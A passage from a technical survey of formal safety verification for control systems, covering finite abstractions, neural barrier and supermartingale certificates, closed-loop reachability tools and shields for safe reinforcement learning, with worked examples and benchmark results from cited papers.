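| Simulation relation with ε = 0.01, δ = 0 | 400 | 99.5% | almost 100% |

Lavaei and colleagues use the heated room's stability to prove that the modeled and real temperatures stay within 0.5 degrees of each other for 100 steps with a probability of at least 98%. In *Temporal logic control of general Markov decision processes by approximate policy refinement*, Haesaert, Soudjani and Abate develop a less conservative way to grid linear systems with noise.

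*Symbolic Control of Stochastic Systems via Approximately Bisimilar Finite Abstractions* (Zamani, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2013) shows how to build a finite model that stays within any chosen expected distance of a random continuous-time system, provided the system is incrementally stable on average. An expected distance of 0.01 still leaves up to a 10% chance that the actual distance at a given moment exceeds 0.1. Bounding the probability for a whole run requires adding up these chances over all its sampling instants.

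### Current tools and problem sizes

The 2025 competition report by Abate, Akbarzadeh and co-authors introduces three new tools. IMPaCT and IntervalMDP.jl build interval models and can run on graphics processors, and PRoTECT searches for polynomial certificates. The report also covers SySCoRe 2.0, which uses simulation relations and can first reduce the number of state variables. SySCoRe's error does not grow linearly with the horizon, so it can give useful bounds for tasks with no time limit, such as eventually reaching a goal without entering an unsafe region.

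The grids still have few dimensions. One benchmark for these tools is a vehicle with three state variables, two for position and one for heading. At the suggested spacing, it has about 15,400 grid points and 99 inputs, which makes 1.5 million combinations. Normally distributed noise can carry the vehicle from any cell to any other, so a full table would contain more than 20 billion intervals. The organisers added this version because the original has seven continuous variables, and tools that use grids often have difficulty with that many.

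PRoTECT, which needs no grid, took 2.2 seconds to prove that a building model with four variables is safe with a probability of at least 99.9%, but it only handles systems with polynomial equations. AMYTISS, an older tool, can recalculate transition probabilities whenever it needs them instead of storing them, which saves memory but takes more time.

### Finite models learned by neural networks

The space of all camera images is too large to grid. But a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) often contains a neural network that compresses each image into a short code, and these codes can serve as the states of a finite model. Because training determines which images share a code, there is no grid radius for a bound, and engineers need another measure of how closely states with the same code match.

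A bisimulation metric is one such measure. It is the smallest distance d between states that satisfies

d(x, y) = max_u { |r(x, u) − r(y, u)| + γ W_d(x, y, u) }

Here r is the reward for input u, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later steps less weight. W_d is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn the next-state distribution of x into that of y. States at distance zero are exactly bisimilar. Lavaei and colleagues cite a related distance for finite models that bounds the difference in the best achievable probability of meeting each requirement in a very broad class. Because the bound covers so many requirements, it can be very conservative for any one of them.

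DeepMDP, which Gelada and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces this metric with two losses that a network can reduce during training. The reward loss L_R is the average difference between the real reward and the model's. The transition loss L_P is the average Wasserstein distance between the codes that really follow and those that the model predicts. If K is a Lipschitz constant of the model's value function, the average error in a policy's value is at most

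(L_R + γK L_P)/(1 − γ)

For a safety probability in a finite model, K can be 1, and the reward loss is zero if every code correctly shows whether its states are unsafe. The bound is then γL_P/(1 − γ). A discount of γ = 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance that the run ends after each step, so runs last about 100 steps on average. If L_P is 0.001, the error is at most 0.099. As in the standard bound, this is roughly the error per step times the number of steps.

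Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2022) apply this idea to discrete codes. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into codes and reconstructs the data from them, to obtain a finite model that a model checker can analyse. To estimate L_P, they record real transitions and average 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the code that came next. On average, this estimate is never below the true loss, but it can be far above it. For example, a perfect model of a fair coin would score 0.5, although its true loss is zero. Estimating such an average to within 0.001 with 99% confidence takes about 2.3 million independent transitions, by a standard statistical inequality.

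The bound is an average over the states that the policy visits, so the error can be much larger in a state the policy rarely visits. The bound may also fail for another policy. Suppose the model is completely wrong in one region and perfect elsewhere. A policy that spends 0.1% of its time in that region has a transition loss of 0.001 and an error bound of 0.099. A second policy that spends half its time there has a transition loss of 0.5 and an error bound of 49.5.

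Engineers run into this problem when they use the learned model to find a better controller, because the new controller may steer the system into states that are rare in the data. They then have to collect new transitions and estimate the losses again. A limit on the loss in every state would hold for all controllers, but proving one from samples requires a further assumption about the states between them, such as a known Lipschitz constant.

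## Proofs about neural-network controllers checked on a grid

If a function's Lipschitz constant is known, checking the function at finitely many points can cover all the states between them. Engineers use this to prove properties of neural-network controllers. They train a second network as a certificate and check its inequalities on a grid, instead of building a finite model. The inequalities also hold between grid points if the certificate satisfies them at every grid point with a margin of more than Kη, where η is the grid radius and K depends on the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the controller and the system's equations.

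### What the certificates prove

A barrier function separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, require three things of such a function h:

- h is at least zero in every starting state.
- h is negative in every unsafe state.
- No trajectory leaves the set where h is at least zero.

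The last condition is the hardest to check because it concerns motion. The control barrier function that kept the drone near its operator ensures this condition through the inequality dh/dt ≥ −αh. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) checks that some permitted input satisfies this inequality wherever h is at least zero. That proves safe control is possible, but to prove that a particular neural-network controller is safe, an engineer has to put the controller's own output into the inequality. A controller that holds its input constant between samples also needs the extra margin derived for the drone.

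A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every trajectory. The tracking models described earlier used a version that compares two trajectories, but an ordinary Lyapunov function involves only one.

In a random system, a disturbance can raise any such function for a step, so the proof has to use averages. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. One example is the function x², which bounded the probability of ever leaving the band in the system x⁺ = wx. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) uses a ranking supermartingale, a non-negative function V whose expected value falls by at least some ε > 0 in every step that starts outside a target region. Since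 V cannot fall below zero, the system reaches the target with probability 1, and from a starting state x₀ the expected number of steps is at most V(x₀)/ε. If V(x₀) is 1 and ε is 0.014, the average is at most about 71 steps.

Lechner and colleagues assume that no disturbance can push the system out of the target region once it is there, so reaching the region is enough for stability. They prefer ranking supermartingales to the usual stochastic Lyapunov functions partly because those functions must be exactly zero throughout the target region, which is hard to achieve with a neural network. A ranking supermartingale alone does not show that the system avoids unsafe states on its way to the target; V must also be large in the unsafe states and small at the start, as in the argument with x².

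### Training a certificate and checking it

Certificates for complicated systems are difficult to find by hand, so engineers use two programs in a loop. A learner trains a network to satisfy the inequalities at sample points, and a verifier tries to prove that they hold everywhere. If the proof fails, the verifier returns the states where it failed, and the learner continues training with them.

The loop that Lechner and colleagues use works as follows:

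1. For each grid point, the program samples 20 possible next states.
2. The learner adjusts V until its average over the sampled next states is lower than its value at the grid point by the required margin. Only shortfalls count as errors.
3. The verifier computes an upper bound on the true expected value at each grid point. It divides the range of disturbances into cells, bounds V over each cell, and combines the bounds.
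4. If the margin is too small at some grid points, the program samples more next states there and returns to step 2.

Training can use an average over samples, but a proof needs the bound from step 3, because the average is only an estimate. The loop ends when every grid point passes or time runs out. If time runs out, the result is inconclusive, since a longer run or a different network might have succeeded.

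The verifier is essential because a network can fit its training points well and still fail elsewhere. Ren and colleagues tested 24 networks meant to be barrier functions and found seven invalid.

### The margin at each grid point

To derive the margin, take any state x outside the target region and a grid point x̃ at most η away. Lechner and colleagues measure distance by adding up the differences along all the axes. They use three Lipschitz constants:

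- L_π limits how fast the controller's output changes with the state.
- L_f limits how fast the next state changes with the current state and input together.
- L_V limits how fast the certificate changes with the state.

The difference between x and x̃ then carries through one step of the system:

1. The controller's outputs at x and x̃ differ by at most L_π η. State and input together therefore differ by at most (L_π + 1)η.
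2. Under the same disturbance, the next states differ by at most L_f(L_π + 1)η.
3. The values of V at the next states differ by at most L_V L_f(L_π + 1)η. This holds for every disturbance, so it also holds for the expected values.
4. The values of V at x and x̃ themselves differ by at most L_V η.

The expected fall at x is the current value of V minus its expected next value, so it can be smaller than the fall at x̃ by at most the sum of the last two amounts. That sum is Kη, where

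K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1)

The inner 1 is there because the state affects the next state directly as well as through the controller. The outer 1 comes from the change in V at the current state.

If V falls by more than Kη at every grid point, it falls at every state outside the target region. Because there are finitely many grid points, the smallest excess over Kη is positive and can serve as ε.

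Suppose L_V = 2, L_f = 1.5 and L_π = 3. Then K = 2 × (1.5 × 4 + 1) = 14. If V falls by 0.07 at every grid point, the radius η must be below 0.005. Reducing η from 0.004 to 0.001 raises ε from 0.014 to 0.056 and, when V starts at 1, lowers the bound on the average number of steps from 71 to 18.

The number of grid points depends on the number of state variables n. In a grid with spacing s, a state can be s/2 from the nearest grid point along every axis, which makes a total distance of ns/2. A radius of 0.005 therefore requires a spacing of 0.01/n, or 100n points along each side of a unit box:

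| State variables | Points per axis | Points in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 400 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 6 | 600 | 4.7 × 10¹⁶ |

At a billion checks per second, the four-variable grid would take 26 seconds and the six-variable grid about a year and a half. Each check involves bounding an expected value, so a billion per second is optimistic.

Conditions that involve only one state need a smaller margin. For example, V is at least 10 in every unsafe state if it is at least 10 + L_V η at the grid points that cover the unsafe set. With the same constants and η = 0.005, the margin is 0.01 instead of 0.07.

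Lechner and colleagues tested the method on two systems, each with two state variables. The controllers had two hidden layers of 128 neurons, and the certificates had one. For an inverted pendulum with random disturbances, the verifier used a grid radius of 0.01, and the whole process took two rounds of training and 176 seconds. The other system needed a radius of 0.002, four rounds and 559 seconds. A square grid with that radius has about 105,000 points outside the target region.

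Neither proof extends all the way to a resting point, where the next state equals the current one, so V cannot decrease. Near that point, V decreases only slightly. The target region must therefore have some width, and a smaller region generally needs a finer grid.

### Steep and discontinuous controllers

A steep controller makes K large. If a network changes its steering command from −1 to 1 as the state changes by 0.01, L_π is at least 200. With the other constants unchanged, K rises from 14 to 605. For the same fall of 0.07, the grid with two variables then needs about 75 million points instead of 40,000, and with four variables it needs about 9 × 10¹⁶. A coarse grid could miss the change in steering, because two neighbouring grid points might lie on either side of it.

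If the controller is discontinuous, no finite L_π exists, and no grid can meet the Kη condition. The controller in the false proof, u = −3c, was discontinuous because its output jumped by 0.6 at each cell border. An engineer who knows where the jumps are can divide the state space along them and check each piece with its own constants. Over-approximating grids do this automatically when the controller uses one input per cell.

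K can also be large when nothing in the closed loop is steep. For example, the smooth controller u = −2.5x turns the same system, x⁺ = 3x + u, into the closed loop x⁺ = 0.5x. With the certificate V = |x|, V decreases by 0.5|x| at each step, and the size of this decrease changes with x at a rate of only 0.5. But the constants L_f = 3, L_π = 2.5 and L_V = 1 give K = 11.5, which is 23 times the true rate. K is this large because the formula allows for a controller that adds to the system's tripling of x, whereas this controller counteracts it. Using a single Lipschitz constant of 0.5 for the whole closed loop reduces K to 1.5.

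Neural networks add to this problem because their exact Lipschitz constants are hard to compute. The usual upper bound multiplies together the maximum stretch of every layer. This product may be far above the network's true Lipschitz constant because the layers often don't reach their maximum stretch on the same inputs.

Lechner and colleagues therefore train for small Lipschitz constants. The learner adds a penalty when L_V exceeds a chosen threshold. When the controller is also being trained, a similar penalty limits L_π. The penalty helps only if training finds a certificate that falls more evenly, so that its smallest fall is larger relative to its steepest slope. Scaling the certificate down would not help, because halving V halves both its fall and K.

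Penalizing the controller's Lipschitz constant, L_π, may make the controller too gentle for its task. In the system x⁺ = 3x + u with the safe band |x| ≤ 0.25, two states that start at opposite ends of the band are 0.5 apart. After one step they are at least (3 − L_π) × 0.5 apart. If L_π is below 2, this distance is more than 0.5, so at least one of the states has left the band. A penalty that pushes L_π below 2 would therefore make it impossible to prove that the controller keeps the whole band safe.

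### Bounds over whole cells

A verifier can bound the certificate's condition over an entire cell instead of checking a grid point and adding a margin. The simplest way is interval arithmetic, which needs no Lipschitz constants but does not track how quantities depend on each other.

In the example with u = −2.5x, consider the cell from 0.1 to 0.2. Interval arithmetic puts 3x between 0.3 and 0.6 and u between −0.5 and −0.25. Their sum is then between −0.2 and 0.35, so the method cannot prove that |x| falls. Near 0.1, it would need cells narrower than about 0.017. Linear bounds avoid this by keeping each quantity as a function of x. They give 3x − 2.5x = 0.5x, which proves that |x| falls across the whole cell without splitting it.

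A neural network is not linear, so the verifier bounds each neuron's response between two straight lines over the relevant range. Combining these bounds layer by layer gives linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output.

Vertovec and colleagues extend this method to barrier functions in continuous time. Their condition contains dh/dt, which depends on the network's slope as well as its value. The slope is a product of terms from every layer, so they bound each term and then the products. They also replace the system's equations with a linear approximation plus a range for the error. These steps give a linear lower bound on the whole condition, and within a triangular cell that bound is lowest at a corner. The verifier again evaluates only a few points, but it needs no Kη margin because the bound holds throughout the cell.

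If the lower bound is high enough, the cell passes. If an upper bound shows a violation, the certificate is invalid. Otherwise the verifier cuts the cell in two along its longest edge and tries again, a strategy called branch and bound. Cells stay large where the condition holds easily and become small where h or the condition is close to zero. If the condition holds with no slack at some point, splitting may never prove or disprove it, so such tools need a time limit.

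The method requires equations that are linear in the input and smooth enough for the error bounds, or at least a known Lipschitz constant for them. It handles several common types of neuron, including tanh and ReLU. On two networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, it took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for dReal, a general-purpose solver. A larger network, with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, took 145 seconds, while dReal timed out. Vertovec and colleagues used a graphics card with only 6 gigabytes of memory.

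The number of cells can still become large. The benchmarks include systems with two state variables and a four-variable system, a pole balanced on a cart. The slowest proof required checking about 3 million cells and took 36 minutes, although its network had only two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

### Solvers and exact checks

dReal belongs to a family of programs that solve satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) problems. An engineer gives the solver a formula that describes a violation, and the solver searches for a state that satisfies it. If it proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid.

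For systems with polynomial equations, some solvers can decide exactly whether a certificate's conditions are violated. dReal also accepts functions such as sines and exponentials, but it works with an error tolerance δ. When it reports no violation, the result is reliable. Otherwise, it reports that a violation exists or would exist after a change of at most δ, so a valid certificate can fail the check.

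Ren and colleagues reduce what the solver has to search. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a ReLU network divides the state space into regions where h has the form w·x + b, with a fixed slope w in each region. A trajectory can leave the set h ≥ 0 only through its boundary, where h = 0. It is therefore enough to check, in each region that the boundary passes through, that

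w·f(x) ≥ 0

at every boundary point, where f(x) is the direction of motion. Ren and colleagues prove that under mild conditions on the set, this is both sufficient and necessary. A failed inequality therefore proves that the certificate is wrong, whereas a failed Kη check may only mean that the grid is too coarse.

Their algorithm finds a first boundary region by repeatedly halving a line segment between a starting state and an unsafe one. It then moves to neighbouring regions through the faces that the boundary crosses. It finds every region it needs if the boundary is connected.

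The method settled all 24 test cases. An earlier method, from 2023, had to consider combinations of neighbouring regions and verified only five. The time depends heavily on both the number of neurons and the number of state variables:

| State variables | Neurons in hidden layers | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | valid | 3.9 s |
| 3 | 96 + 96 | valid | 5.5 hours |
| 4 | 48 | valid | 2.8 hours |
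| 6 | 8 + 8 | valid | 5.8 minutes |
| 6 | 20 | valid | 5.5 hours |
| 6 | 12 + 12 | invalid | 8.6 hours |

With six state variables, the uniform grid in the earlier calculation would need 4.7 × 10¹⁶ points, which is too many to check. This exact method can handle six dimensions, but only for very small networks.

### A finite model of the network and its plant

Engineers can also treat a neural-network controller as part of the system and build a finite model of the whole closed loop. Because the controller is fixed, an ordinary simulation relation is enough.

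*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) verifies the safety of a robot whose neural network steers using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. In a known environment, the robot's position determines the LiDAR image, so the team divided the floor into regions rather than building an enormous grid over all possible images. Within each region, every beam keeps hitting the same flat wall, so its reading changes linearly with the robot's position.

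Within such a region, the ReLU controller is made up of linear pieces. A solver goes through the possible combinations of active and inactive neurons and discards those that contradict the network, the sensor or the robot's motion. The remaining combinations determine the transitions of the finite model. A standard search then identifies starting positions from which the robot never hits an obstacle.

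This approach covers unlimited time and can include the sensor, but it needs strong assumptions: the robot's equations are linear with discrete time steps, the obstacles are known and have flat sides, and the LiDAR never turns. The proof also covers the robot's positions only at the time steps, not between them.

### Following the closed loop forward in time

If a proof only has to cover a few seconds, engineers can use closed-loop reachability, without a certificate or a grid over the whole state space. The tool starts with the set of possible initial states and bounds the network's outputs over it. It then encloses every state the system can reach during one control period, and uses the enclosure at the end of the period as the next starting set. If none of the enclosures contains an unsafe state, the system is safe from every initial state in the set until the chosen time limit, including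 between samples.

The main difficulty is that the enclosures are slightly too large and their errors can build up. The better tools track how the control input depends on the state, for example with linear bounds. They can also split the initial set and follow each part separately.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four such tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same hardware. The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove the requirement for the full initial set.

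| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
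| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | no proof | no result | no proof |

The quadrotor has twice as many state variables as the largest system Ren and colleagues checked. The proof is possible because the tools follow only the states the quadrotor can reach in five seconds from a limited initial set. In that set, its positions and velocities vary by up to 0.4, and its angles and rotation rates are zero. CROWN-Reach had to divide the set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach succeeded only when the range of each position and velocity was 100 times smaller.

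The navigation results show how much training can speed up verification. Two controllers of the same size have the same task of reaching a goal without hitting an obstacle. One was trained on individual states and the other on whole sets of nearby states, which encourages similar outputs for similar inputs. CORA verified the second controller about 180 times faster. But robust training does not guarantee safety. In a double-pendulum benchmark, the tools found a violation by the controller labelled more robust, while two of them proved that the less robust one met its own, looser requirement.

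To find violations, CORA first simulates random runs. Ordinary simulations have numerical errors, so when a run appears to violate the requirement, CORA encloses that run with a reachability calculation to confirm the violation. Using this or similar methods, the tools showed in less than seven seconds that an airplane with 12 state variables violates its requirement.

The tools have become faster over the years. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) reports speed-ups of up to a factor of ten over the previous year. Between 2025 and 2026, JuliaReach cut its time for the less robust double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14, but the tools proved and refuted essentially the same cases as before. Docking is still unsolved, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to its nonlinear safety requirement. A cart-pole benchmark is difficult because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so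 errors can build up over 500 steps. CORA solved it only after shrinking the range of each initial variable to 40% of its original size.

The networks are also small by the standards of modern machine learning, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Verifiers can analyse larger networks in isolation, but in a closed loop they must bound the network's outputs again in every control period.

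The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller acts continuously instead of holding its output between samples. For a single pendulum, the other three tools proved that the controller meets its requirement when it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. With continuous feedback, however, immrax found a run from one corner of the initial set that does not enter the required range of angles in time.

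## Shields that block unsafe actions during reinforcement learning

A proof about a neural-network controller covers only one network, so engineers must repeat the proof whenever they retrain the controller. A shield blocks or replaces a learning agent's actions when, according to a model, they could lead to a safety violation. With a shield, engineers do not need to verify the network, so it can be any size and can change at any time.

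Blocking unsafe actions is especially useful in reinforcement learning, because the agent has to try actions before it knows their consequences. Engineers can penalise dangerous behaviour in the reward, but the agent learns from the penalty only after it has behaved dangerously.

### From a safety game to a list of allowed actions

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an overview in Communications of the ACM, explains the method with a delivery drone that moves between the squares of a city map. The drone picks a direction, but a southwest wind may push it diagonally into a different square. To build the shield, a computer treats the wind as an opponent and solves the same game as for an over-approximating grid. It marks the squares that contain buildings, then keeps marking any square from which the wind can push the drone into a marked one,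 whatever the drone does. In each unmarked square, the shield allows only actions that cannot lead to a marked one. A drone that starts in an unmarked square and takes only allowed actions therefore never crashes in the model. The agent can choose whichever allowed action earns the most reward.

Engineers can install the shield in two ways. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, while a post-shield replaces the agent's choice if it is not on the list. A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, but it can disrupt learning if the agent receives the reward for an action it did not choose.

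When no action is completely safe, a shield can limit the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps. Checking each step separately can exceed this limit. In another example from Könighofer and colleagues, action A is safe, action B causes a violation with probability 0.1, and the total risk over four steps must not exceed 0.1. Taking B once is acceptable if the agent takes A from then on. But a shield that repeats this reasoning at every step, without counting the earlier risk, allows B four times, which raises the total risk to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

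Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model". If the model omits something that affects safety, the shield cannot prevent the resulting violations. They also assume that the model has finitely many states and discrete time steps, so the guarantee for a continuous system depends on how the engineer builds the finite model.

### Filling in the grid from samples

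*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) presents shields for several continuous systems, including a bouncing ball that an agent must keep in motion. Each bounce randomly reduces the ball's speed by 3% to 15%. Every 0.1 seconds the agent may hit the ball downwards, which works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. The agent fails if the ball comes almost to rest on the ground, and it should hit the ball as rarely as possible. Without a shield, a trained agent hit the ball about 48 times in two minutes, but its strategy was not safe, despite a penalty of 1,000 for failing.

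The grid divides the ball's height and velocity into cells. As with any over-approximating grid, the shield is safe for the real system if the grid includes all the real transitions. Finding these transitions exactly can take enormous computing time even for the ball, and for some nonlinear systems no algorithm can do it. A reachability tool can instead compute a set that contains them, but this is slow because the tool must analyse every combination of cell and action.

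Brorholt and colleagues therefore use simulation. They call their approach the barbaric method, a term they credit to the computer scientist Oded Maler. They place n evenly spaced points along each axis of a cell, simulate each point for one period under each action, and add a transition from that cell to every cell where a simulation ends. With n = 4, the ball example requires 16 simulations for each cell and action. For random effects, they either sample the random values too or use the worst one, such as the greatest loss of speed in a bounce.

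Every transition found by sampling is real, but sampling may miss some. The model is therefore an under-approximation, and its errors make the system look safer than it is. The centre-to-centre model in the false proof was the extreme case, with one sample per cell.

More samples do not remove the problem. For example, the system x⁺ = 1.2x has no input and a single safe cell from −0.1 to 0.1. If the computer simulates the points −0.075, −0.025, 0.025 and 0.075, they move to −0.09, −0.03, 0.03 and 0.09, all inside the cell. The sampled model then has only one transition, from the cell to itself, so the system is safe forever in the model, even though every real state except 0 eventually leaves the cell and the point at 0.075 leaves on its second step. Samples on the edges of the cell would reveal the exit here, but when trajectories curve or jump, the states that leave can lie anywhere between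 the samples.

### What the tests found

Brorholt and colleagues tested a shield by letting an agent choose actions at random for a million episodes while the shield corrected them. They preferred a random agent because a trained one might rarely attempt anything unsafe. The table shows their results for the ball.

| Cells | How transitions were found | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | 4 samples per cell and action | 1 min 50 s | violation found |
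| 900,000 | 16 samples | 2 min 14 s | no violation |
| 3.6 million | 4 samples | 16 min 49 s | no violation |
| 3.6 million | 16 samples | 19 min | no violation |
| 3.6 million | 256 samples | 56 min 32 s | no violation |
| 3.6 million | enclosures, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | no shield for the starting state |
| 3.6 million | enclosures, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | proved safe |

The random agent ran a million episodes without a violation, which implies with 99% confidence that its chance of a violation is below about 1 in 200,000 per episode. The sampled shield and the proved one largely agreed on which actions to allow, though the proved one was slightly more cautious.

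The team also found no violations with the shields for three larger case studies: a car following another car, a voltage converter and an industrial oil pump. The grids had between 310,000 and 7 million cells, and the slowest shield, for the oil pump, took 5 hours and 23 minutes.

The converter results show that a shield can pass every test even when its model is missing transitions. On the grid of 310,000 cells, two samples per axis produced a shield that passed all million episodes. With three or four samples per axis, the algorithm found more transitions and discarded the starting state, so it produced no usable shield. These transitions are real, so a complete model on this grid would have no shield for that state either. The two-sample shield existed only because its model lacked those transitions. It may still be safe, since the grid itself is conservative, but the safety game gives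 no reason to believe it is.

Brorholt and colleagues also trained agents without shields, using penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 for violations. They repeated each training ten times and evaluated each agent on 1,000 runs. Larger penalties made the agents safer but did not guarantee safety. Unshielded agents with small penalties had the lowest running costs of all the agents, but they violated the safety requirement.

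### Cells that follow the motion

The ball's grid needs so many cells partly because the ball's trajectories run diagonally across the rectangular grid. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2024) defines the grid in coordinates that suit the motion better.

In the simplest example, a point circles the origin, where there is a round obstacle. A point that starts outside the obstacle never hits it. On a coarse rectangular grid, however, each cell contains points at several distances from the origin, so some point in a cell outside the obstacle moves into a cell marked unsafe. Its starting cell must then be marked too, and the marking spreads until it covers the whole grid. If the grid uses angle and radius as coordinates, every point stays in its own row of cells because its radius never changes, and the marking does not spread.

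In general, let f translate original states into the new coordinates, and let C be a cell there. The computer finds the successors of C under an action a in three steps. It translates C back into the set f⁻¹(C) of original states, applies the system's equations to that set to get δ(f⁻¹(C), a), and translates the result forward:

f(δ(f⁻¹(C), a))

It then adds a transition to every cell that this set touches. Brorholt and colleagues prove that the resulting shield is safe for the original system. The proof holds even if f maps several original states to the same new coordinates, because f⁻¹ then returns all of them.

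For the ball, they use velocity and energy. With height p, velocity v and a mass of 1, the energy is

E = 9.81p + v²/2

The ball's energy, E, stays constant in free flight. A ball with E below about 39.2 can no longer reach 4 metres, so the agent can't hit it again, and every bounce takes more energy away. The boundary between the states the agent can save and those it can't therefore lies close to a curve of constant energy. In the original coordinates this curve is a parabola, which takes many small rectangles to follow.

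| System | New coordinates | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite among obstacles | angle and radius | 176,400 | 27,300 | 161 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | energy and velocity | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |

The third case study, a pole balanced on a cart, has no such constant. The team ran the marking algorithm for only three rounds on a coarse grid to roughly locate the boundaries between allowed and forbidden actions. They then fitted a cubic curve midway between the boundaries and measured the pole's angular velocity relative to that curve, which reduced the grid from 900 cells to 400. Finding a good transformation therefore depends on either knowing the physics or having a rough solution to start from.

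The shields also become small enough for simple hardware. The decision tree for the ball's shield shrinks from 940 nodes to 49. The tool *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) produces such compact shields for random hybrid systems, including models that call external C code, and passes them directly to a learning program.

### What makes a shield sound

The theorem about transformations holds, but the team's implementation finds transitions by sampling, so its shields have not been proved safe. A sound shield needs a grid whose transitions cover every possible move, as in the earlier over-approximations. If the system must also be safe between decisions, the grid has to account for the motion between them.

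Samples can provide such an enclosure if the engineer knows how fast nearby states separate. If every state in a cell is within ρ of a sample, and one period multiplies distances by at most L, then enlarging every simulated end point by Lρ covers every state the cell can reach in one period. In the system x⁺ = 1.2x, the samples were 0.05 apart, so ρ is 0.025 and the margin is 0.03. The end point at 0.09 becomes an interval that extends to 0.12, which reveals the exit.

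The bouncing ball has no such L. Two balls on nearly the same path can end a period with opposite velocities if one lands just before it ends and the other just after. An engineer would have to split the cell along the line that separates these cases, or use a reachability tool that handles the bounce.

A sound shield must also leave a safe action in every cell that the system can reach. The safety game ensures this only for the actions in the model, so the real machine must be able to carry them out in time. Some tools allow the least risky action when no action meets the risk limit, which lets the agent continue, but the guarantee no longer holds for that state.

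Finally, the model's errors must have a known bound so the game can allow for them. Runtime monitors derived from hybrid-systems proofs can check such bounds during operation. When nobody knows the equations well enough to state a bound, engineers have to estimate one from data.

### Learning the model's probabilities

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the intervals of an interval Markov decision process from samples and require safety under the worst probabilities in them. Their shield enforces the limit on total risk by keeping a budget. In the example with actions A and B, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. Taking B uses all of it, so only A remains available afterwards. Every policy that follows the shield provably meets the limit if the intervals contain the true probabilities. Under further conditions,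 the shield also lets the agent earn almost as much reward as the best policy that is safe for all the intervals.

The intervals narrow slowly because they must all be correct at once. With 10,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval may be wrong with a probability of only 0.000005. If a particular accident never occurs in 1,000 samples, the upper limit on its probability is still about 1.3%, and after 20,000 samples it is about 0.06%. Proving that a transition is impossible requires a further assumption, such as a known minimum for every nonzero probability.

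The team tested the method on media streaming, a grid world and a version of Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. With too few samples, some intervals were so wide that no shield existed. Whenever a shield existed, the agents met the safety limit in the evaluation runs. Agents whose shields treated the estimated probabilities as exact often violated the limit with small and medium samples.

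These experiments estimate probabilities for a finite set of states. When a grid divides a continuous space into cells, the probability of a transition usually varies within each cell. Samples from a cell then estimate an average that depends on where in the cell they fall, and the interval around that average may not contain the probability at every point.

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, address continuous states directly. They assume that every transition probability is a weighted sum, with unknown weights, of d known functions of the state and action, called features. They also assume a finite list of actions, a Lipschitz constant L for the features, and a small safe region to start from. At each grid point, their method estimates the probability of staying safe, then subtracts one allowance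 for limited data and another for the grid, equal to dLη, where η is the grid radius. Their theorem requires fresh data to certify a region that the learner chose using earlier data.

They tested the shield on a simulated car that must gather momentum in a valley to climb a hill:

| Learning algorithm | Runs without a violation, unshielded | With shield | Runs that reached the goal, unshielded | With shield |
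|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (a neural network) | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA (a linear method) | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The improvement is large, but the theorem does not explain it. The experiment used 108 features and a grid radius of about 0.005. When the features are scaled as the theorem requires, the steepest one has a Lipschitz constant of about 20, which makes the grid allowance about 11. Subtracting 11 from a probability gives a bound below zero, which certifies nothing. Hashimoto and colleagues tuned the strength of the confidence term and describe the online procedure as a practical template motivated by the theory, so the results are evidence from testing.

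### Continuous actions and a backup controller

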